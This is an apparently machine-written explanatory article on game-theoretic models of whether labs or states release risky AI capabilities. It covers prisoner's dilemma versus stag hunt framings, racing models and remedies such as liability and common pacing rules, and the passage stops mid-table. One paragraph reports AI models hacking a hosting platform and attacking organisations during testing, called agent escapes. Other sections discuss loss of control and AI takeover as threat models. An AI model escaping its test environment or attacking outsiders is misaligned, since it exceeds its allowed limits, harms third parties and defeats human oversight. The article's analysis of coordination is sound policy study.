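# Game-theoretic models of the unilateral deployment of dangerous AI capabilities

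## The release decision and the games used to describe it

In unilateral deployment, one company or state decides alone to release a risky AI capability, although others share the risk. The capability might help users break into computer networks or design a pathogen, or let an AI system do AI research with little human supervision. Analysts use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study when an actor will release such a capability and what sort of agreement could change its decision.

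Analysts disagree about which game best describes the release decision. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls an October 2026 meeting about AI systems that design their own successors. Some people there described the choice to start such a process as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started, yet each gains by starting. Others at the meeting thought this was the wrong game. Alternatives include the stag hunt, where each actor would refrain if it trusted the rest to refrain; chicken, where each wants the other to give way; and a public good that can be supplied only if enough actors are careful. Some analysts instead focus on honest differences in how actors judge the danger, or on the pressure to move first.

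### What counts as deployment

Deployment is the step that makes an AI system available for its intended use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places it after data collection, two stages of training and the work of building the model into a usable system. The two moves in the games below are therefore *release*, which means deploying the risky capability, and *hold*, which means not deploying it. An actor that holds may well continue development.

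A developer can release a model in several ways. It can offer public access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the model on its own servers. It can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. It can also use the model only inside its own organisation, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls internal deployment.

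The risks of internal use are easy to overlook. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper point out that such systems often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and wider permissions, such as being able to launch new training runs. Systems still under test can also harm outsiders. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing.

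Those cases also show that the line between development and deployment can be blurred. Statutes in California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Both also require large developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines that word. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release. Kwon and Casper observe that developers can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, with no single moment of deployment. Conitzer models the choice as whether to press a button. He concedes that the button is mostly a convenience, but adds that people could create a real one by agreeing on a clear red line.

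### Why it matters that some releases are final

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can still update the safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down after launch. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer loses all these options once people have downloaded the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open-weight releases as "one-directional" because the owner of a closed model can release its weights later, but nobody can recall them afterward. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so the description is unlikely to reflect hostility to open release.

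Hosting platforms can take down copies of a released model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual misusers. A determined misuser can still keep a copy or find one elsewhere. Fixes are limited in a similar way, because they reach only the users who choose to install them.

An actor that withholds a model's weights this month can still release them next month, but an actor that publishes them cannot take them back. Publication also partly takes the choice away from the other actors, who can punish the release but not undo it. Wrongly withholding a model delays its release and the research and local uses that open models make possible, whereas wrongly releasing it allows whatever harm the worst user does with it.

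### Players, moves and payoffs

A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. In the games here, two actors, A and B, choose at the same time. Each payoff covers everything the actor cares about: revenue, prestige, security, and its share of the expected harm. A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B holds | B releases |
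|---|---|---|
| A holds | R, R | S, T |
| A releases | T, S | P, P |

An actor gets T when it alone releases, R when both hold, P when both release, and S when it alone holds. The letters come from older work on the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff.

In Conitzer's example, starting a self-improvement process gives the actor that starts it a benefit of 1, and every process that either actor starts causes each of them expected damage of r. With r = 3/4, an actor that releases alone gets T = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. If both hold, each gets R = 0. If both release, each gets the benefit but suffers the damage twice, so P = 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. An actor that holds while the other releases suffers only the damage, so S = −3/4.

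A's *best response* is the move that gives A the highest payoff given what B does. If B holds, A gets 1/4 by releasing and 0 by holding. If B releases, A gets −1/2 by releasing and −3/4 by holding. Releasing is therefore A's best response in both cases. A move that is the best response to everything the other side might do is a *dominant strategy*. The same reasoning applies to B, so both release and get −1/2, although each would have gotten 0 if both had held.

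Joint release is the only *Nash equilibrium* here, meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but its outcome isn't necessarily good, and a game can have more than one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, neither wants to leave, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

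### The five orderings

The order of the four payoffs matters much more than their sizes, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is right to give little weight to the exact numbers in such tables. An actor's choice depends on two comparisons. Comparing T with R gives its best response to an actor that holds, and comparing P with S gives its best response to one that releases. Comparing R with P shows whether both actors would prefer joint restraint to joint release.

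In the table below, 4 is an actor's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The stag hunt and harmony can have other rankings that meet the stated condition.

| Game | Condition | T | R | P | S | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both release |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both release |
| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S, R > P | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both hold; both release |
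| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Only A releases; only B releases |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both hold |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both actors release, but in deadlock both prefer this to joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example in which the choice is between unsafe and safe development rather than release and hold. Its payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, the same players can face a social dilemma instead, because unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster that falls only on the player who takes it. Two safe players expect 59 points in total. Two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about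 13 percent.

The stag hunt, or trust dilemma, is named for hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither holding nor releasing is dominant. Both actors rank joint restraint first, so each wants to hold if the other does. But in the version in the table, holding alone is the worst outcome for either actor, so even a well-meaning actor will release if it has enough doubt that the other will hold.

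In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. When the release decision is modelled this way, each actor would like to be the only one to release, but would rather hold if the other is certain to release. In both pure-strategy equilibria, one actor releases and the other holds, and each actor prefers the equilibrium in which it releases. If both release, they get the outcome that both rank last.

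In harmony, each actor does better by holding, whatever the other does. Harmony is on the list because an actor can be in this game without knowing it. Conitzer's example becomes deadlock if r is 1/4 and harmony if r is 3/2, when starting the process does the actor that starts it more harm than good. An actor that underestimates the risk will therefore release against its own interest.

A *mixed strategy* is a plan to choose between moves at random with fixed probabilities, such as releasing one time in three. Chicken and the stag hunt each have one further equilibrium, in which both actors use mixed strategies and each actor's probabilities give the other the same expected payoff from either move.

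These games all treat release as a single yes-or-no choice by two actors in identical positions. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider this too coarse for AI models that help both attackers and defenders of software. In their game, the developer's important decision is who gets access first and for how long.

### More than two actors

With more actors, the payoffs depend on how their choices combine, and the rule for combining them can change the game. In the examples so far, the damage adds up, so two self-improvement processes are twice as bad as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which such processes either always end in disaster or never do, nobody knows which, and a second one adds no danger to the first. With r at 3/2, this assumption turns the harmony game into a stag hunt, because once the other actor has started, the danger is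 there anyway and joining in at least brings the benefit. Conitzer guesses that the right model lies somewhere between the two.

The same difference matters in a group of ten or twenty. Where harm depends on the sum of releases, each actor that withholds release slightly reduces the total, whatever the others do. AI-written fraud might work roughly this way, with each new unguarded model adding to it. Where a single release does all the damage, the least careful actor determines the outcome for everyone. This is a weakest-link game, and open weights can come close to it, because once one developer in ten has published its files, the restraint of the other nine does not make them unavailable. A threshold public-goods game falls between these two cases. Safety survives as long as at least k of the n actors withhold release, so one actor's choice matters only when it determines whether the count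 reaches k.

### Sorting AI coordination into games

An essay in the 2018 Acheson Prize issue of the *Yale Review of International Studies* was an early attempt to sort such decisions into games. It models the United States and China as each deciding whether to keep to a common safety regime or pursue advanced AI outside it, and uses four games: prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken and stag hunt. Each state's payoff is the chance of a beneficial AI times its value to the state, minus the chance of a harmful one times the loss. Under the regime, members share the benefits.

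Different beliefs can put the same two states into different games. Suppose each state gives any solo project a 70 percent chance of going well and the regime a 75 percent chance, and values success at 13 and disaster at −7. Each gets 4.9 if both go alone and 3.125 if both join the regime, and the game is deadlock. Suppose instead that each gives a solo project a 50 percent chance and the regime a 90 percent chance, and values success at 10 and disaster at −9. The game is now chicken. Each gets 3.6 if both join and −4 if both go alone, while a state that goes alone when the other joins gets 4.1 and leaves the other with −0.9.

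The author invented the numbers and admits that states could hardly estimate the real ones. The author also mistakenly calls cooperation the dominant strategy in the stag hunt. In the essay's own table, a state that faces a defector gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If cooperation were dominant, states would not need to trust each other to cooperate, and the need for trust is all that makes a stag hunt difficult. The scheme has held up better than its details, and later writers have argued over the same labels. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits two of the later works with recasting the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

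Part of the difficulty is that descriptions of a risk seldom include the payoff comparisons that distinguish one game from another. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.1 to match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model identified strategic interaction in 604 entries and matched each of these to three games on average, though its instructions favoured inclusion, which raises the average. But after the team spelled out full scenarios and discarded the unclear ones, two human readers agreed on the game in 26 of 30 cases.

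Two laboratories that both release could be playing a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, a stag hunt in which each expected the other to release, or chicken in which each expected the other to back down, so their behavior alone does not show which game they are in. The remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold is unreliable without inspection and a penalty large enough to make the payoff from releasing alone (T) lower than the payoff from holding together (R). In a stag hunt, T is already below R, and the laboratories need good evidence that the other will hold. In deadlock, neither laboratory wants an agreement, so negotiation will fail until somebody changes the risk or the laboratories' view of it. In chicken, a laboratory that publicly binds itself to hold makes release its rival's best response.

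## The case for a prisoner's dilemma: release pays whatever others do

A company that releases a risky capability keeps the revenue and prestige, while most of the harm falls on other people. If it withholds the capability, it avoids only its own share of that harm and may lose customers to a rival that releases. Analysts who see a prisoner's dilemma here think the company does better by releasing whatever its rivals do, because it gains a lead if they withhold and avoids falling behind if they release.

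Some developers describe their own position in much the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Amodei calls for *pacing*, or limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up, and thinks this will take coordination across the industry. The obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, is that a firm may expect its competitors to keep racing even if it eases off.

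An actor can gain from release even when the total harm is much larger than the benefit. In Conitzer's example with n actors, each self-improvement process gives a benefit of 1 to the actor that starts it and does damage r to every actor. An actor gains by starting a process if r is below 1, but if all n actors do so and n × r is above 1, they are all worse off than if none had. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for any r between 1/2 and 1 with two actors, and between 1/10 and 1 with ten. With ten actors and r = 0.9, each process does nine times as much damage as good, but each actor still gains 0.1 by starting its own.

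Most of the formal models deal with how fast or how carefully actors develop AI, and have no separate release decision. Racing ahead with fewer precautions stands in for releasing, and a slower or safer pace stands in for holding.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

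A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by dropping its precautions.

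Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at total safety if that value exceeds 1.

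When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams each choose s = 1/5 and the chance is 80 percent. If every team chose total safety, each would have the same chance of winning and there would be no disaster. But any one team would then gain by cutting its precautions a little, and the others would do the same. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two moves.

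What the teams know about each other also matters, and in an unexpected direction. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's both choose total safety. Once a team learns that its own capability is low, it cuts its precautions to stay in contention. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low.

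Extra teams can also reduce the danger, but only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With e = 1/2 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

The model has a serious limitation when applied to the release decision, because in it somebody always builds the AI. No team can stay out, and a losing team does no harm, however reckless it was. The model therefore fits a world where someone will release the AI regardless and the open question is how careful the first developer will be.

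### The two RAND models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, model countries instead of teams in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The first country receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control or new weapons.

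When both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. The table shows the payoffs, with values calculated for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4.

| Payoff | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (accelerates alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| R (both at baseline) | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| P (both accelerate) | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
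| S (alone at baseline) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (1/2 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in the example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than this value and a stag hunt if c is larger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the prisoner's dilemma label for AI and reserves it for the classic nuclear arms race.

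P is above S in both columns because the model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, joining in adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues call the game of chicken unrealistic for AGI, but that conclusion depends heavily on the fixed cost, which they list among the model's limitations. If c = 1 and a second accelerating country adds a further cost of 3 to each side, P falls to 2, below S, and the game becomes chicken.

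In the second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or the loss of control over AI. Both RAND models therefore allow an escape from the dilemma when the shared danger is great enough, but neither establishes how great the danger is.

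### How fast three labs would race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan calculates how much slower AI labs would go if one rule bound them all. Gan follows three labs through a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge grows every month and makes each later stage less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each stage better prepared, though it also spends longer there.

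A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise each lab keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A lab that arrives a year before both rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

The labs speed up for two reasons. A lab that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, which Gan calls the *hazard externality*, and each month of delay improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize. To see how these combine, let H be the cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly risks. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H).

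Delaying by one month lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The lab gets only a third of the safety that a month's delay by all three labs would bring, so it accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut H by at least 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 0.083. Under a common rule that delays all three labs, none loses ground to a rival, so a cut of 0.0025, one thirty-third as large, is enough.

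The table compares the outcomes. The middle rows remove one force at a time or have a single lab slow down.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule share | 0.06% for it, 35% for the others | 69 months for it, 20 for the others | 57% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
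| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent can still be a lot of compute, because in the model compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Over 69 months compute grows almost 3,000-fold, so by the end that share is more than the lab's total compute at the beginning.

If only one of the three labs adopts the share set by the common rule, risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would if the rule bound all three. The other two slow down somewhat but still reach the end of the takeoff period in about 20 months, and the restrained lab is exposed to the risk they create.

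Labs in Gan's model can choose any speed, but the dilemma is easier to see if they have only two options, the racing share and the common-rule share. With payoffs in units of a lab's basic value, the model's formula gives each lab 1.59 if all three go slowly. A lab that races alone gets 2.24, even though its racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 percent to about 39 percent. If one rival races, a lab gets 0.92 by racing and 0.54 by going slowly. If both rivals race, it gets 0.48 by racing and 0.34 by going slowly. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, but all three do worse if they all race than if they all go slowly.

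The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are scenario assumptions, not evidence about real labs. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model's contribution is an estimate of how far a common rule would move labs away from such a race.

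That estimate depends on how dangerous racing is to begin with. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points when the chance starts at 75 percent. The contest also accounts for a smaller share of the gap between racing and the common rule. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap if it is removed before the hazard externality and 39 percent if it is removed after, an average of 65 percent. In the 25 percent case, the average is 44 percent.

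In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five. Gan assumes that extra labs add no danger if every lab keeps the same pace, so the increase comes from labs racing harder. They do so because each lab bears a smaller part of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, and Gan finds that all of them would slow to the common-rule pace. This is at odds with the view that open release is the typical reckless move. But the catastrophe in Gan's model comes from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. The analysis leaves out outsiders who misuse a published AI model and foreign rivals who read the findings, so it gives little support to publishing the weights of an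 AI model that could help somebody design a pathogen.

### Making release less attractive

Promises alone do not solve a prisoner's dilemma, so remedies have to change the payoffs, most directly through a penalty. In the first RAND example with c = 1, accelerating gains a country 1 if the other stays at baseline and 2 if the other accelerates. A fine above 1 makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate unless the fine is above 2. If inspectors catch one violation in four, these thresholds rise to 4 and 8.

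Liability addresses the hazard externality. A lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take into account all the hazard it added, which is roughly the case in the third row of the table above. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, still more than five times as high as under the common rule. Labs would also still compete for the prize. A company destroyed by a catastrophe cannot pay damages, so liability would have to cost the company something beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

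Sharing the prize weakens competition between teams, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues represents as lower enmity. To reduce enmity, they suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge into joint projects. When no team knows anybody's capability and μ = 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 1/2 lowers the chance of disaster with two teams from 50 percent to zero. In Gan's model, a prize that does not depend on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent.

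A binding common rule deals with both forces. A voluntary pledge to go at the same pace would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again, and Gan expects the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before. Extra safety work does not replace a limit on speed either. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. Adding the common rule would lower it to 4.1 percent.

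In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits and pacing. Government involvement also matters because competitors that agree to slow down may face legal problems under competition law. Amodei acknowledges in the first essay that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

Yet Amodei doesn't think restraint always loses. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Such rewards raise the payoff from holding, and if they were large enough there would be no dilemma. But the evidence here is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. Anthropic's first steps also suggest that the rewards are stronger for some kinds of restraint than for others.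 In September 2026 it committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but it looked to industry-wide coordination for limits on speed.

### Repetition, and a winner that ends the game

Actors that meet repeatedly can punish each other. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, each side holds back until the other releases, and always releases after that. A release then brings a short gain followed by a permanent loss.

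Abraham and colleagues add this to their model by letting the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries then collect interim returns on their investment. Each gets C if both stayed at baseline or D if both accelerated, and a country that accelerated alone gets F. Joint restraint can last under the grim trigger if

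c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(1/2 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains from one round's head start. When p is close to 1, the future matters so much that restraint can last if C is larger than D.

Repetition allows restraint but does not guarantee it. Accelerating in every round can still be an equilibrium, and in Root's model repetition makes the rivalry worse. Restraint also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither can face retaliation after that round, so both accelerate in it. This makes restraint pointless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

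A harder objection is that the first country to build AGI might gain a lead that nobody could ever overcome, so the threat of later punishment would not deter it. Nuclear deterrence has less of this weakness, because a country that suffers a nuclear attack may still be able to strike back.

The objection holds in some cases but not others, as the RAND formula shows. With c = 1, a head start again worth 2, and no interim returns, the condition becomes 1 > 2(1 − p). Restraint can therefore last if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one half, even though the game is certain to end eventually. Cooperation depends on how likely the game is to end before the other side can respond. As that chance approaches one, the condition approaches c > 2, the same as in the game played once, and repetition no longer helps.

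Secrecy has a similar effect. The formula assumes that a country notices its rival's acceleration after one round. With the same numbers and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint holds if detection takes six rounds but breaks down at seven, when the chance that AGI arrives before any punishment passes one half. Because a country can punish only the acceleration it detects, Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

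A more worrying assumption in the formula is that the first country's head start disappears once the second country also accelerates, leaving the two with equal chances again. If the head start lasted, the country that broke the agreement would keep its full advantage of 2, and restraint would require c > 2 however small the chance of AGI in each round. The objection is therefore strongest where an early lead is self-reinforcing, for instance because a lab's AI speeds up that lab's own research.

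Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a follower can catch up. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Pacing doesn't require government enforcement, but it is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. However, profits in this model flow continuously and only a disaster ends the game, so no firm can win a final prize that shuts its rival out for good.

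## The case for a stag hunt: each would hold if sure the others would

A laboratory that loses control of its own AI is harmed along with others. If the risk of this is large enough, releasing alone is worse for the laboratory than joint restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. People who favour this model think distrust is the main obstacle to restraint.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts AI with missiles and nuclear warheads. A warhead mainly harms the enemy, and its owner mostly has to fear the enemy's response. Superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field) could escape the control of the state that built it and threaten that state as much as its rival.

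The argument is therefore strongest for loss of control. A company whose published model helps criminals commit fraud bears little of the harm, so T may well stay above R. In most of the models below, building superintelligence corresponds to release and not building it to holding.

### When winning stops being worth the risk

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, has the simplest version. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If one builds, it loses control of its system with probability p, and both sides then get the doom payoff D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other side gets L for losing. The post sets L at −W, assuming the winner takes its gains from the loser.

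If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's system matters, because it can defeat any later one or stop it from being built. A second builder therefore adds no danger. The table uses W = 1 and D = −9.

| Payoff | Formula | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (builds alone) | (1 − p)W + pD | 0.5 | −1 |
| R (neither builds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both build) | pD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
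| S (only the other builds) | −(1 − p)W + pD | −1.4 | −2.6 |

Building alone beats joint restraint if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the doom loss. The two sides of this comparison are equal at

p* = W/(W + |D|).

Below p*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, T is less than R and the game is a stag hunt, since R is greater than P and P is greater than S unless doom is impossible or certain. The threshold p* is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent, or 1/(1 + 9), if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

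The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence cannot work unless leaders put the chance of doom well above 50 percent. Ash thinks the fear of losing will drive everyone to build, because a country that holds while its rival builds in secret cannot strike back. But the payoff from losing, L, does not appear in p*. If one side holds, the other cannot lose the race, so it decides whether to build by comparing a gamble between winning and doom with the status quo. L affects only P and S, and P stays above S as long as winning is better than losing.

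The game is a stag hunt only if joint restraint lasts. Suppose p is 20 percent, losing is as bad as doom, and joint restraint carries a 30 percent chance that the rival later builds alone before anyone can respond. R is then 0.3 × −9 = −2.7, while T is still −1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Ash's worry therefore applies again, because the agreement might fail.

The assumption that only the winner's system matters is just as important. If each system built had its own independent chance p of causing doom, a second builder would add a lot of danger. With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the game would be a stag hunt only if p were between 10 and 11 percent, and it would be harmony above that. The post's author accepts in the comments that harmony becomes possible if a loser's system can also cause doom.

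### How much trust holding requires

Even above p*, each side will build if it is sure enough that the other will. Let q be the probability that the other side holds. Holding is the better choice if

q ≥ (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

P − S is what a side loses by holding when the other builds, and R − T is what it gains by holding when the other holds. In the LessWrong model, the condition simplifies to q ≥ (1 − p)W/(p|D|). With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

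| Chance of doom, p | Confidence needed that the other side holds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

The post calls an agreement feasible in principle from p = 10 percent, but at that point each side would have to be completely certain that the other would hold. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Anyone who thinks it is exactly 10 percent, and weighs doom at nine to one, would build if they had any doubt that the other side would hold.

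Game theorists call an equilibrium *risk-dominant* if its move is the better choice for an actor that thinks the other is equally likely to build or hold. Here holding is risk-dominant only if p is above 2W/(2W + |D|), which is about 18 percent in the example. Between 10 and 18 percent, joint restraint is an equilibrium that both sides prefer, yet two sides that know nothing about each other should both build.

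The more a side fears losing, the more confident it must be that the other side will hold before it will hold too. At p = 20 percent, it needs 44 percent confidence if losing is as bad as winning is good, but 80 percent if losing is as bad as doom. Ash is right that this fear makes restraint harder, but wrong about which game it produces.

Distrust can lead both sides to build, even when it is mistaken. At p = 15 percent, each side will hold only if it is at least 63 percent confident that the other will. If each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is a hardliner who will build regardless, its confidence cannot exceed 60 percent. Both will then build, even if neither is a hardliner.

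### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They challenge the view that the United States must race because the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. They accept that the winner would gain this advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first, and then ask what else would follow.

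If the premise is true, a rival has reason to attack American data centres before the United States finishes the project. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. They might not attack if they did not know about the project, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or they might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. A system able to overwhelm any army would also be the worst system to lose control of. If the government did keep control, the few people in charge of the system might have more power than a democracy could restrain.

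Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A state should then hold if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and joint racing widens.

That is true for their numbers but not in general. The confidence needed depends on R − T and P − S, and P − S may be very large for a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it does not. It considers Chinese supremacy as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would hold.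 If the risks of war and domestic tyranny raised the chance of ruin from building to 40 percent, 60 percent confidence would be enough. Their case for imperfect verification therefore depends on those added risks being large.

*Against racing to AGI*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum posted in July 2025, arrives at the stag hunt by starting with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them and changing one at a time.

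| Change to the payoffs | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
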